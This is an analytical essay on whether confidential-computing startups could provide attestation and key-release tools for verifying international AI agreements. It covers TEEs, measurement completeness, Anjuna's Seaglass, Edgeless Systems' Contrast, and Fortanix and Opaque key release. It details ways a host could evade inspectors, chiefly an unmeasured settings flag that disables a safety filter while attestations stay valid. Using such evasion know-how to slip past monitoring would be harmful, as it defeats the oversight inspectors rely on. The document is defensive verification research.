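# Confidential-computing startups as potential suppliers of AI verification infrastructure

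## What these firms sell and what treaty verification needs

Confidential computing means running programs inside a protected part of a processor, where the machine's operator cannot read the data or secretly alter the code. Encryption has long protected data in storage and in transit, but processors ordinarily work on unencrypted data, which anyone who controls the operating system can read. Chip makers have spent about a decade building hardware to protect data during processing. Because this hardware is awkward to use on its own, a small software industry has grown up around it.

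Fortanix, Anjuna, Edgeless Systems and Opaque Systems are startups in that industry. Fortanix (2025) describes a key-management product that gives decryption keys to an AI workload only after checking the hardware and software it runs on. Anjuna sells Seaglass, which moves existing applications into protected hardware without changes to their code. Seaglass first ran on the large American clouds, and Azoulay-Rozanes announced in July, in *Confidential Computing for the Data Center* (2026), that it now also runs on customers' own servers. Edgeless Systems, of Bochum in Germany, makes tools for managing fleets of protected workloads and runs Privatemode, an AI service that it markets to government agencies and healthcare providers (Edgeless Systems, *Confidential AI with NVIDIA*, 2026). Opaque came out of a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and its platform adds rules on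 data use and an audit trail to protected AI workloads.

States that agreed to limit AI development would face a similar problem. Each would want proof of what was running in data centers it did not control, but none would want to hand over its own models to get it. Whether the startups could help depends on how similar the two problems are.

### What a trusted execution environment is

The protected part of the processor is a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave. The standard definition comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers. The consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines a TEE as an environment that provides a level of assurance that outsiders cannot view the data in use, alter that data or alter the running code. Outsiders include the machine's own operating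 system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), the system administrators and the owner of the hardware.

Memory encryption provides most of an enclave's protection. The enclave's data is stored encrypted in the machine's main memory. An encryption engine on the processor decrypts the data as it enters, the program computes on it in isolation from everything else on the machine, and the engine encrypts the results as they leave. The keys stay in hardware, where no software can reach them at any privilege level. The host, the party that owns or operates the machine, still supplies the enclave with memory, disk and network, but sees only encrypted data. It can also watch the pattern of memory accesses, which encryption does not hide.

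The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. On an ordinary cloud server, that is practically everything. Confidential computing tries to reduce it to the chip with its firmware and whatever the user chooses to run inside the enclave. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, doubts that the base is usually reduced this far. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) points out that cloud providers often add their own firmware to the part that nominally belongs to the user, and that the user frequently cannot inspect it.

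### How a chip proves what it is running

Isolation alone would be of little use to a remote party, who would have to trust the host's claim that an enclave exists. Attestation proves that it does, through a process that begins when the machine is switched on.

At power-on a processor executes code from read-only memory. That code loads firmware, the firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the core of the operating system, and the operating system starts the application. In a measured boot, each stage takes a cryptographic hash of the next before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file: change one bit of the file and the fingerprint comes out completely different, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file to match. The chip folds each new hash into a register by a simple rule,

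new value = H(old value ‖ H(next component)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software can extend the register in this way but cannot set it to a value of its choosing. The final number therefore depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. This number is the measurement.

The chip then signs its evidence with an attestation key derived from a unique secret it received during manufacture. The key's certificate chains to a root certificate that the chip maker publishes. In the Confidential Computing Consortium's example, the verifier (the party checking the evidence) opens a secure channel and sends a fresh random challenge. The trusted hardware gathers its evidence and signs it together with the challenge, and the machine returns the result.

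The verifier then checks that the certificate chain leads back to the chip maker and that none of the keys is on a revocation list. The signed evidence must include the challenge, or the host could be replaying an old attestation. The firmware version must have no known vulnerabilities. Finally, the measurement must match a reference value, and trusting that value depends on people rather than hardware. The verifier can't learn how a program behaves from its hash unless somebody it trusts has examined the source code and can show that this code produces that hash.

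Even a valid attestation covers only the moment of signing. Depending on the design, it may also miss code loaded after startup. ANSSI notes that the hardware hashes the initial contents of the enclave's memory, but pages that software adds later go unmeasured unless each stage of the boot checks the next. On its own, a valid attestation also doesn't locate the enclave. It shows that a genuine enclave exists somewhere, but not necessarily on the machine the verifier is connected to. Two techniques make attestation more useful. Channel binding includes the key for a network connection in the signed evidence, which ties the attestation to that connection. With key release, a separate service withholds the decryption keys for data or model weights until the attestation passes, so a workload that fails the check can't decrypt them.

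Everything above depends on the root of trust, which is the chip maker's keys and circuits. Anyone who held the vendor's signing keys could produce a valid attestation for software that never ran, on a chip that does not exist. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the origin of these keys the hardest part of the technology to accept, which is understandable when the parties are governments.

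### Process enclaves, confidential virtual machines and GPUs

Intel's SGX, the oldest widely used design, protects a single process. A programmer puts the sensitive part of an application in the enclave and leaves the rest outside, with narrow channels between them. The protected code can be small, which makes it easier to review, but splitting the application means rewriting it. To avoid that, many users load a compatibility layer into the enclave so that it can hold a whole program, which gives up much of the size advantage. SGX also does not support GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. Of the products above, MarbleRun, one of Edgeless Systems' tools, manages SGX enclaves.

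A confidential virtual machine (CVM) protects an entire virtual computer, including its operating system. The main versions are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. The market has moved toward CVMs because they run existing software unmodified. The Anjuna (2026) release for AMD servers runs an existing application in its container (a standard software package) without changes. Opaque's platform relies on AMD's hardware for encryption and attestation, according to AMD's *From Risk to Resilience* (2026). The size of a CVM is a drawback for anyone who has to check it, because the protected boundary contains a full operating system and a flaw in any part of it may undo the protection.

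Large AI models need many GPUs, and the CPU's encryption does not cover a GPU's processing cores and memory. NVIDIA's H100 and later chips therefore have their own confidential-computing mode and attestation. In the usual arrangement, according to Intel, a confidential virtual machine (CVM) on the CPU establishes trust in the GPU, exchanges keys with it and then moves data across an encrypted channel. Some products combine the evidence from both chips into a composite attestation. The reason, according to Fortanix, is that if only the CPU attests, an attacker who has compromised the GPU might extract model weights while the CPU's evidence looks normal.

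None of the four firms makes the chips. Their software arranges, checks and acts on attestations whose credibility comes from AMD, Intel or NVIDIA, so a break in a chip's security also compromises their product, however well written the software is.

### What verifying an AI agreement involves

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues define verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. They rate rules on data-center computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after about five years of serious effort. The central difficulty they identify is that one state cannot reliably see what another state's computers are doing without that state's cooperation.

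*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what such cooperation would have to deliver. It considers AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. A party declares which large clusters it owns and what it uses them for, including the models, data and code, ideally through technology that keeps these secret. One rule might require developers to test a powerful model for its usefulness to weapon-makers before deploying it widely. The verifier then has two tasks.

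Treaty verification must check that declared compute was used as claimed and that there is no large undeclared compute. The first task requires confirming that the declared training or deployment happened as described, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rule demands, because a host could accurately declare a forbidden activity. Undeclared compute could be hidden behind reported workloads in a known data center or located in an unreported facility. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheating state will target the check it is most likely to evade, so a regime is about as strong as its weakest check.

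To meet these goals they propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job if built out fully:

- security features inside the AI chips;
- network taps that record the data passing between chips;
- analog sensors that measure such things as power draw;
- whistleblower programs;
- interviews with personnel;
- national intelligence.

The startups' products belong to the on-chip layer, which appeals because it offers direct evidence. With sensors and taps, a verifier has to infer from outside what a chip is doing, whereas a chip with the right features could sign certificates stating which code and data produced a given model, or which model produced a given output. Enclaves could also let a verifier run confidential tests on a model without seeing the model itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart,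 2024) singles out this use. If measurements show that the model being tested has the same code and weights as the model in service, the host cannot substitute a less dangerous model for the test.

These firms face two complications. First, the design that Baker and colleagues sketch depends on secure boot, which prevents a chip from running system software without an approved signature, and treats confidential computing as a helpful extra. Secure boot is essential because a verifier wants the monitoring software present at all times, and a host can decline to start an optional enclave. Second, enclaves can interfere with network taps, another layer of verification, because taps reveal little when traffic is encrypted. The proposed remedies are to disclose keys to closely supervised chips or to switch off confidential computing, the product these firms sell, during normal operation.

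Baker and colleagues worry most about the security of the on-chip layer. The chip that runs a workload also produces the evidence of what was run, commercial pressure favors speed over security, and designers usually cannot fix a flaw in finished silicon. They estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They acknowledge that existing features might be secure enough, but they clearly do not expect it.

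### A curious cloud operator and a cheating state

In the commercial setting, a customer rents a machine and worries about threats on the provider's side, such as a rogue administrator or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. The customer chose the software, knows what its hash should be, owns the secrets, and can leave if the worry grows.

A treaty changes these roles. The host owns the machines, wrote the software and holds the secrets, while the verifier controls none of them. The host has no reason to steal the model weights from the enclave, because they are its own, but it might want to produce a false attestation. This changes which security failures matter. An attack that exposes a workload's data is a disaster for a hospital but may not matter to an inspector, unless the data include the inspector's confidential test questions. An attack that extracts the attestation key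 makes attestations worthless to the inspector, because the host can then sign whatever it likes.

The confidential-computing industry's declared aim is to make attacks by the operator not "economically or logically viable". It has never claimed to stop a state adversary, and the Confidential Computing Consortium notes that nation-states may weigh the costs of an attack differently. The Consortium's list of threats in scope covers malicious software, attacks on the attestation protocol and simple physical tampering, such as plugging a device into a port. It excludes prolonged invasive work on the chip and interference with the chip's manufacture or the creation of its keys. A state that keeps the machines in its own buildings for years, with its own laboratories nearby, can attempt the invasive work, and a state with influence over a chip maker can attempt to interfere with manufacture or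 key creation.

ANSSI goes further and advises against relying on the technology even where a commercial provider might be actively hostile. It recommends that users in that position move to a provider they trust or buy and guard their own hardware. A treaty verifier cannot follow this advice because its job is to check the suspect's machines. It could, however, add physical safeguards that cloud customers rarely get, such as tamper-evident cameras and inspections of randomly chosen servers, which might allow it to detect some of the excluded attacks. A host can always shut down an enclave, which for a cloud customer is just an outage, but a treaty could treat refusal to attest as a breach.

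People disagree about how much of the gap commercial progress will close. Gloria Z is fairly hopeful because companies already sell private AI services built on CVMs and must make them auditable to win customers, and an arms-control regime could use the results. But Gloria Z concedes in the same post that a company gains little from hardening its product against extreme adversaries. I think this point matters more, because customers pay for protection against the attackers they fear.

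### Six premises

For the startups to be plausible suppliers of verification infrastructure, something like the following has to be true.

1. Their tools produce evidence that a distrustful party can check. The measurement has to cover everything that affects the workload's behavior, and the verifier must be able to work out the expected value without taking the vendor's word for it.

2. That evidence survives a hostile host. Both the firms' code and the processors beneath it must hold against a state with physical possession, and researchers have broken each kind of processor in question.

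3. It covers all the relevant compute. An attestation describes one enclave, while a treaty limits what a whole country does, including on machines that run no enclave.

4. The firms can deliver and last. An agreement might need support across very large numbers of chips for many years, from companies that live on venture capital and corporate contracts.

5. Rival states would accept them. Opaque is in San Francisco and Edgeless Systems in Bochum, and the hardware they rely on comes from American designers. A Chinese inspector would have reason to ask who else holds the keys.

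6. They offer something other suppliers do not. Red Hat sells software that releases secrets only to attested workloads, including on networks with no outside connection, and Google, as Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, set out, is expanding its own range.

These premises are not equally important. If the evidence cannot be trusted when the host is hostile, no software on top of the chip can fix that, and the verifier will have to rely on guards and cameras again. A failure on coverage would matter less, because the tools might still be useful for a narrower job, such as running an agreed test on a declared model. If only the last premise fails, a treaty could make heavy use of confidential computing without any of the four firms getting a contract.

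## How Anjuna and Edgeless Systems make a workload identifiable

A verifier that traces an attested hash to source code it has reviewed can still be misled if the hash omits something that affects how the workload behaves.

Engineers use the term "measurement completeness" for a measurement that covers everything affecting what the software does. Gloria Z thinks gaps in coverage are perhaps the most likely way for an attestation scheme to fail, since a cheat who finds one can change the software's behavior without breaking any cryptography. The gaps usually involve mundane inputs such as feature flags, start-up arguments and environment variables, which are named settings a program reads when it starts.

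Completeness does not require hashing every input. Suppose the measured code is M, and the host can feed it some unmeasured input u, such as a settings file. The verifier wants to know that a property P holds, for instance that every prompt passes through a safety filter. The attestation fixes M and leaves u open, so the verifier has to establish that

P(M, u) holds for every u the host can supply.

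A developer can do this by including u in the measurement, or by writing M so that it rejects any dangerous u. If the developer does neither, the host can produce a valid attestation for a workload that breaks the rule.

Anjuna makes a separate machine image for each application and derives the application's identity from that image. Edgeless Systems instead starts every workload from the same general-purpose image and attaches a policy that restricts what may run in it.

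### Seaglass: one image per application

Anjuna's Seaglass turns an application's container into a disk image that boots as a confidential virtual machine (CVM). On June 10, 2026, Anjuna released the first Seaglass version for AMD SEV-SNP on bare metal, meaning servers with no cloud provider's software underneath. This version matters most for a treaty, because a state under inspection would probably run its own machines.

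An engineer first runs one command that combines the container with Anjuna's own programs and, if needed, a configuration file. The build outputs an enclave ID, as Anjuna's *Creating secrets and policies* describes, and the engineer enters this ID into the Anjuna Policy Manager with the secrets the workload may receive. The Policy Manager is a plugin for HashiCorp Vault, a common program for storing passwords and keys. When the host starts the image, the new CVM sends its attestation to the Policy Manager, which checks it and releases the secrets if the ID matches. In Anjuna's description of the cloud version, the machine boots its kernel, attests, collects its secrets and copies them into a sandbox before it starts the application.

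Anjuna's *Disk image options* lists the model and number of virtual processors among the things that affect the measurement, so an inspector who rebuilds an image with the default four processors will get a different measurement from a host that chose eight. The check can also run without an internet connection. An administrator carries a description of the server to a connected machine, downloads AMD's certificates for that chip and carries them back. Anjuna's *Provisioning attestation certificates for offline verification* says the administrator must repeat this after each firmware update. A military data center might accept such an inspection more readily than one that needs a live connection to AMD.

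Anjuna describes what the identity covers in most detail for its cloud version. One hash covers the bootloader, and another covers the disk's partition table. A third covers the kernel, its start-up options and Anjuna's programs. The last covers the application: every file in the container, plus the configuration file with its environment variables, the command that starts the program and the user account it runs under. Seaglass combines all of these hashes into the enclave ID. The coverage is broad and includes settings that developers often forget.

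The cloud version also relies on the cloud provider. On Microsoft's Azure, for example, the hypervisor gives each CVM an identity block signed with a key that only Azure holds, and the Policy Manager uses that signature to recognize a genuine Azure machine, according to Anjuna's *Attestation configuration*. On bare metal, the customer can supply the signing key. This removes the reliance on Microsoft, but if the customer is the state under inspection, that state vouches for the image with its own key.

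Every software update changes the enclave ID, and companies that frequently update do not want to rewrite their policies each time. Anjuna therefore lets a policy accept any image signed with a given key, whatever its measurements. This is sensible for a company checking its own software, but a verifier that accepted such a policy would learn only that the host had approved the software it runs. The verifier would have to insist on policies that name the exact enclave ID, and approve each update.

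Anjuna's *Managing policies* explains that workloads fetch secrets only at boot, so revoking a policy stops new enclaves from obtaining them but does not affect enclaves already running. An inspectorate that withdrew its approval of an image would still need the host to restart the machines.

Seaglass has had bugs that could let the running image differ from the measured one. Anjuna (2026) reports that its cloud version 1.18, released in August, fixed a bug that could silently run the wrong container if several on the build machine had matching names. Two years earlier, the company fixed a more serious flaw that let an attacker alter the container after Seaglass had measured it. Both were ordinary bugs, but either could have caused an inspector to see a correct hash while the wrong program was running.

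### Contrast: one image and a policy for each workload

Large data centers use Kubernetes, a system that takes a description of the desired workloads and assigns them to machines in small groups of containers called pods. The host runs Kubernetes, so the host decides which containers each machine receives. Contrast lets the host keep assigning containers but prevents it from substituting different ones.

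Contrast starts each pod in its own CVM, from an image that contains only Contrast's components. The launch measurement of this image is the same for every workload on a given platform and Contrast version. On its own it therefore says nothing about the application, whose identity comes from a runtime policy. Edgeless Systems' *Policies* sets out how the two fit together:

1. Contrast's command-line tool reads the deployment files and writes a policy for each pod. The policy records the exact hash of each container image, the command it may run and the environment variables it may receive.
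2. The host starts a CVM and puts the hash of the document containing the policy into a field that the chip includes in its signed report.
3. Software inside the CVM hashes the document it has received and compares the result with that field. If they match, it passes the policy to the agent that takes the host's instructions, and the agent refuses any instruction the policy does not allow.
4. The pod sends its attestation to the Coordinator, a central service that itself runs in a CVM.
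5. The Coordinator looks for the policy's hash on a list of approved workloads. If it is there, the pod gets a certificate for communicating with the rest of the deployment.

If a host altered the policy but left the old hash in the report, the software inside the CVM would detect the mismatch. If the host wrote the new hash instead, the Coordinator would detect that it was not on the list. Both checks assume that the attestation comes from the machine at the other end of the connection, an assumption that a relay flaw in Contrast has called into question.

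The Coordinator's list is part of a file called the manifest. A verifier attests the Coordinator and reads the manifest instead of checking every pod separately, which would be convenient for an inspector with thousands of machines to check. Edgeless Systems' *Set manifest* states that workloads will not start until the Coordinator has a valid manifest.

Edgeless Systems' *The manifest* describes the rest of the file, including several fields that could be useful for an inspection. The manifest sets minimum firmware versions, and Contrast compares them with the version that the processor has committed to, because the operator can roll back provisional firmware at any time. The manifest can also list the permitted chips by serial number. If the list is empty, any genuine chip is allowed, wherever it is. If inspectors filled it in, an attestation would identify particular processors that they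 had seen. Edgeless Systems warns that somebody has to read the serial number from the machine in person, since a remote connection might lead to a different machine, so setting up this feature would require a site visit.

Anyone who holds one of the owner keys named in the manifest can replace the manifest. An operator can make the manifest permanent by creating a deployment with no owner keys. In a treaty, omitting the keys would stop the host from swapping the approved list after an inspection, but every legitimate update would require a new deployment and another round of checks.

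Edgeless Systems openly discloses what its policies do not prevent. The host cannot add environment variables, run extra processes in a container or change the container's image. But as of version 1.26, it can start containers in any order, leave some out, and omit expected environment variables. Contrast also does not check the integrity of storage volumes other than the container's main one. Kubernetes users commonly keep settings in ConfigMaps and mount them as such volumes, so an important part of a program's configuration may go unchecked.

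Inspectors could not rely on policies that the host generates. Edgeless Systems tells customers to generate policies in an environment that the workload's owner trusts, because anyone who tampers with the process can compromise the whole deployment. In a treaty the owner is the host, so inspectors would have to regenerate the policies from the deployment files on their own computers and compare hashes.

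Edgeless Systems has three other open tools. Constellation runs every machine in a Kubernetes cluster as a CVM, so it protects the whole cluster rather than each pod. MarbleRun manages groups of SGX enclaves, and EGo is for writing SGX applications in Go. Constellation's documentation includes pages for a forthcoming version, but that is only weak evidence of continued work, and it is unclear whether the firm still maintains MarbleRun and EGo. An inspectorate should get a written commitment to maintenance before building on any of the three.

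### What a foreign inspector could rebuild alone

Chips hash the compiled program rather than the source code people read, and a reproducible build links the two. If independent parties compile the same source on their own machines and get files bit-for-bit identical to the published program, they can be fairly confident that the program came from that source. Ordinary compilation doesn't produce identical files, because the output includes timestamps and other details that vary between machines. Even Nix, a build system designed to control such differences, doesn't guarantee identical files, and NixOS, the project behind Nix, cautions that two builds may match by chance.

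Edgeless Systems has the clear advantage here. Edgeless Systems' *Overview* states that Contrast relies on open-source code and reproducible builds, and that all its reference values can be audited. For Constellation, Edgeless Systems' *Reproduce released artifacts* explains that users can rebuild the artifacts instead of checking the company's signature, which avoids having to trust its release process. It also notes that peculiarities of the build machine might still affect the result.

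Anjuna supplies Seaglass as an installer from its customer portal. Anjuna's *Prerequisites and installation* mentions a software bill of materials, which lists the components in the package, but gives no steps for rebuilding the installer from source. The list helps a customer check the components for known vulnerabilities, but it cannot show that they do only what their names suggest. Anjuna has a public code repository for the Policy Manager but describes its contents as scripts for deploying the product.

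An inspectorate would need Anjuna's consent to use its commercial product, and probably to examine it. Edgeless Systems calls Contrast's code open source in its overview but doesn't name a license. The license terms would matter because some licenses let anyone read the code but restrict running it in production, and because an inspectorate might want to maintain its own version if Edgeless Systems failed or a government told the company to stop cooperating.

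Suppose a Chinese inspector had to check an American data center without help from either firm. With Contrast, the inspector could compile the published components in Beijing, compute the expected launch measurement, generate the policies from the deployment files and compare everything with the manifest. On Intel machines, the inspector could also check the software module that creates the CVMs, because Intel publishes build instructions for it. The latest security versions of AMD's firmware are harder to identify. According to Edgeless Systems, AMD provides no accessible way to look them up, so users have to download firmware packages and read the release notes.

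With Seaglass, the inspector could run Anjuna's installer on a separate machine with the same container and check whether it produced the same identity. This would be harder in the cloud version, because each build gives the partition table a random identifier. Two builds from identical inputs should therefore have different enclave IDs, and the inspector would have to compare the component hashes one by one. A match would show that the host had used Anjuna's product as supplied. To learn what that product does inside the enclave, the inspector would have to trust Anjuna, obtain its source code or reverse-engineer the compiled programs.

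Anjuna could narrow this gap without publishing its source. One way is to build the software on a service that both sides trust, and Gloria Z gives GitHub Actions as the common choice. Microsoft owns GitHub, however, so a Chinese inspector may not trust it. *Attestable builds* (2025) proposes compiling the software inside a TEE, which then attests that a given program came from a given snapshot of the source. This needs only small changes to an existing project, and Anjuna could show the snapshot to an auditor privately. It would help an inspector who trusts the chip but not Anjuna, but would do much less for one who doubts the chip maker, because the evidence about the build depends on the same root of trust as the evidence about the workload.

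Edgeless Systems' openness lets inspectors check Contrast by rebuilding it, but most of the work would remain even if the rebuild matched perfectly. The application inside the container belongs to the host, and it mainly determines how the model behaves. For an AI developer, that application includes a closely guarded proprietary inference server. Inspectors would need to review this code too, presumably in a secure room under strict rules, and then confirm that it produces the measured container.

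### A measured filter and an unmeasured flag

Imagine a treaty that lets a state run a powerful model only behind a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The host packages an inference server, the model file and the filter in one container. Inspectors have read the server's code, tested the filter and recorded the expected measurement,

m = H(server ‖ model ‖ filter).

When the server starts, it reads a settings file from a separate volume that the measurement does not cover. If the file contains the line "filter = on", each prompt goes to the filter before it reaches the model, and if the line is "filter = off", the prompt goes straight to the model. Developers have good reasons to include such a switch, such as checking whether the filter is causing a fault.

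The host starts the server with the filter on, and the inspectors receive a signed report containing m. The next day the host restarts the server with the filter off, and the inspectors receive another signed report containing m. Both reports are genuine, and they differ only in details such as the inspectors' random challenge.

From either report, the inspectors can conclude that a real processor with acceptable firmware started a CVM, and that the server, model and filter had the approved contents. They can't tell whether any prompt went through the filter. If the settings file also sets the folder the server loads its model from, they can't tell which model answered either. Sending a forbidden test prompt would help a little, but the host could turn the filter on just for the test.

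Whether this cheat would work with Contrast depends on where the engineers put the switch. It would work if the switch were in a mounted ConfigMap, because Contrast does not check that volume, but not if it were a command-line argument, because the policy fixes the arguments. If the switch were an environment variable, the host couldn't change "on" to "off", but it could omit the variable, and the server would skip the filter if it treated a missing value as "off". Putting the filter in its own container would also be risky, because the host can leave that container out.

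Seaglass would detect the change if the switch were an environment variable in the measured configuration file, because the two settings would produce different enclave IDs. But a policy that accepted any image with the host's signature would accept both, and not every setting comes from the measured file. In Anjuna's version for Amazon's cloud, variables in a separate encrypted configuration override the ones set when the engineer built the enclave. The inspectors would have to know who controls that configuration.

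The more reliable remedy is for the developers to change the server itself, either by removing the switch or by making the server refuse to answer unless the filter has approved the prompt. The property would then hold whatever the settings file contained. Inspectors would need to find and read every path from a prompt to the model, including any that an administrator can open after startup. Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025) point out that the attestation of CVMs covers only measurements taken at boot, so a control panel that turned the filter off an hour later would leave m unchanged.

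### The audit of WhatsApp's private AI service

The example is invented, but such gaps are common enough that Meta, a well-funded company, left several in a real system. The service, now called Private Inference, runs AI features such as summaries of WhatsApp messages inside CVMs, so that even Meta's own staff cannot read the messages. It uses AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Before the launch, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for ways around the protection, including ways open to insiders with physical access to the machines. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 problems, eight of them of high severity, found in twelve engineer-weeks of work.

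One closely resembles the unmeasured flag. The CVM loaded environment variables from a disk that the host supplied, without validating or measuring them. A malicious insider could have used a variable to make the system run extra code with full privileges, and users' phones would still have accepted the attestation. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta fixed this by making the CVM validate the variables strictly and reject the dangerous ones. In the notation above, this fix changed M and left u unmeasured.

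The measurement also left out the tables that the hypervisor gives a virtual machine at startup to describe its hardware. A hostile hypervisor could have used these tables to define a fake device with access to the protected memory. Meta closed this gap with a custom bootloader that verifies the tables.

Hess and colleagues also found a flaw in how Meta hashed model weights and prompts for outside reviewers. The hash covered the files' contents and order but not their names. An insider could therefore rename files so that the server used the instructions for short conversations in place of those for long ones, without changing the hash. The effect was minor, and the auditors rated the flaw low severity. Under a treaty, the same mistake could mean that inspectors had approved the right files in the wrong roles. More seriously, Hess and colleagues found that the CVMs running the language models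 did not verify the GPUs' attestation.

Meta had the same problem tracing the hash to source code that an inspector would have with Seaglass. Outsiders could not rebuild its CVM images from public sources, and the auditors noted that changing a single instruction in one program might be enough to plant a backdoor. Meta responded with automated builds that record where each program came from. The records make it easier for Meta's own reviewers to trace the programs, but Meta still could not make the builds fully reproducible when Trail of Bits wrote about the audit in April 2026.

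None of this code came from Anjuna or Edgeless Systems, so the audit isn't evidence of flaws in their products. Seaglass measures environment variables by default, and Contrast restricts them, which suggests that buying such a tool would have prevented at least one of Meta's mistakes. Trail of Bits regards the problems as implementation gaps, not faults in the basic idea, and says Meta fully fixed 16 of them before launch and partly fixed four more. It also expects other developers to make the same mistakes.

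The auditors worked in unusually good conditions, with the source code, the documentation, access to the running machines and a client that wanted them to succeed. Treaty inspectors might get the code, documentation and access after hard bargaining, but a state that meant to cheat would have a strong incentive to leave one small input unmeasured and make it look like an oversight.

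## How Fortanix, Opaque and Privatemode tie keys and data to attestation

Even a complete measurement only gives the verifier information, so a workload with the wrong hash can still run. With key release, the model weights or data stay encrypted, and a key service gives the decryption key only to a workload whose attestation satisfies a policy.

### How an attestation unlocks a key

Opaque published a detailed protocol for key release in September 2026. Its Weight Custody Manifest is an open standard for AI developers whose customers insist on running a model on machines they control. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how it works:

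1. The developer encrypts the weights and signs off on the conditions that the customer's infrastructure must meet.
2. The customer starts a protected workload, which requests a single-use challenge from a key broker.
3. The CPU, and the GPU if the conditions require it, sign evidence that ties together the challenge, the workload's measurement and a transport key.
4. The broker checks the certificate chains, the signatures, revocation and freshness.
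5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that workload can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The transport key provides a form of channel binding. The host relays all these messages and can copy the broker's reply, but it can't decrypt the copy without the private half of the key, which stays in the enclave. The developer can withdraw access later, but this stops a running workload only if the workload must request its key repeatedly.

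Opaque reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. Its public demonstration doesn't confirm this. Pogorelec found that the demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary program, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 published tests check the protocol's logic and don't test any chip. Like any attestation scheme, the exchange also fails if an attacker extracts a chip's signing key.

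Two parties that distrust each other can both use key release on the same enclave. Suppose a state has model weights W, and inspectors have secret test questions Q. The two sides agree on a program E, review its code and work out its measurement m. Each encrypts its own secret and tells its own key service to release the key only to an enclave with measurement m. The enclave then computes

score = E(W, Q)

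and outputs only the score. The inspectors never see the weights, the state never sees the questions, and either side can prevent the test by withholding its key.

The parties could also require joint consent to unlock a single secret. An enclave generates a key K and splits it so that K = K₁ ⊕ K₂, where ⊕ (XOR) combines two strings bit by bit. Each party keeps one share, which on its own reveals nothing about K. The enclave has to generate and split K because a party that did so could keep a copy.

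This second arrangement usually wouldn't let inspectors switch off a foreign model, because a state that trained the model on ordinary machines already has the unencrypted weights and can run them elsewhere. A foreign key share gives lasting control only over weights that have never left an enclave, so the training would have to take place inside one. The secret test doesn't have this problem, because the inspectors wrote the questions and the host has no other copy.

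### Armet AI and Fortanix's key service

Armet AI is Fortanix's platform for running AI agents on sensitive data, either on a customer's own machines or in a cloud. It relies on Fortanix's Confidential Computing Manager to register workloads and handle their attestations, and on Fortanix's Data Security Manager to hold the keys. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* documents a setup that uses both products.

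The model provider first builds the image for a confidential virtual machine (CVM) and encrypts the weights. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires the image's hash to be on record before any production key is released. The image disables remote login, which removes one way for an administrator to change the CVM after startup. The operator then boots the CVM with the GPUs assigned directly to it, and the CPU signs a report on what was loaded.

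Each GPU signs its own report, which according to Fortanix covers the GPU's identity, firmware version, driver state and memory-isolation settings. The report usually goes to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which compares it with NVIDIA's reference measurements and returns a signed token if they match. Once the attestation succeeds, Fortanix's Confidential Computing Manager issues the workload a certificate. Fortanix's Data Security Manager then releases the model key if the policy allows it, and the workload can decrypt the weights.

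If the CPU and GPU produce separate reports, an operator might pair a good CPU report with a report from a GPU in another machine. Composite attestation is meant to prevent this. *Composite Attestation* (Gururaj, 2026) describes a design for Fortanix in which the CPU enclave's measurement includes a verified reference to the GPU's attestation, and the verifier accepts or rejects the two together. Gururaj's claim that this makes it impossible to hide a compromised GPU behind a clean CPU report is too strong, because it assumes that nobody can forge a GPU's report or present one from another GPU.

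Intel offers a similar service. It checks the CPU evidence itself, forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS and, according to Intel, issues one signed token that covers both. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) is a draft common format for such results on Azure, written by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA. A common format would spare inspectors from writing separate software for each supplier, but this one covers only one combination of chips and cloud.

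Who runs these services matters a lot for a treaty. If the host used Fortanix's online version, its machines would need to connect to Fortanix to get certificates and keys, and Fortanix could refuse to provide them. Fortanix also supports customer-run installations, which need only ordinary servers, so an inspectorate could run its own copy of Data Security Manager and decide when to release a key.

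Dependence on NVIDIA is harder to remove. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends checking GPUs through the company's cloud. A site with no outside connection can use a local verifier instead, if someone has downloaded the reference data in advance. The check then works without contacting NVIDIA, but the reference data and the root of trust still come from NVIDIA.

An outside auditor of an Armet AI deployment would mainly receive logs. Fortanix advertises consistent audit logs and keeps keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing them. Operators can see attestation heartbeats, failed certificate requests and each access to a key. An auditor could use these records to reconstruct when workloads passed attestation and received keys. But whoever runs the key service also keeps the log, so an inspectorate would want to run the service itself, or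 at least receive the signed attestations behind each entry.

In NVIDIA's reference design, the model provider controls the policy for releasing the key, and the customer controls the infrastructure and its availability. Inspectors with secret tests could take the model provider's role, and the host could take the customer's. NVIDIA describes Fortanix's software as one validated implementation and says that other key managers could do the same job.

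### Privatemode: checking before sending

Armet AI uses a key service to check the workload, while Edgeless Systems' Privatemode leaves the check to the user's own software. Privatemode, formerly called Continuum, runs language models in enclaves. The user installs a small proxy program or builds the same functions into an application with Edgeless Systems' development kit. According to Edgeless Systems' *The confidential GenAI service*, this software verifies the service's CPUs, GPUs and code before it sends any data.

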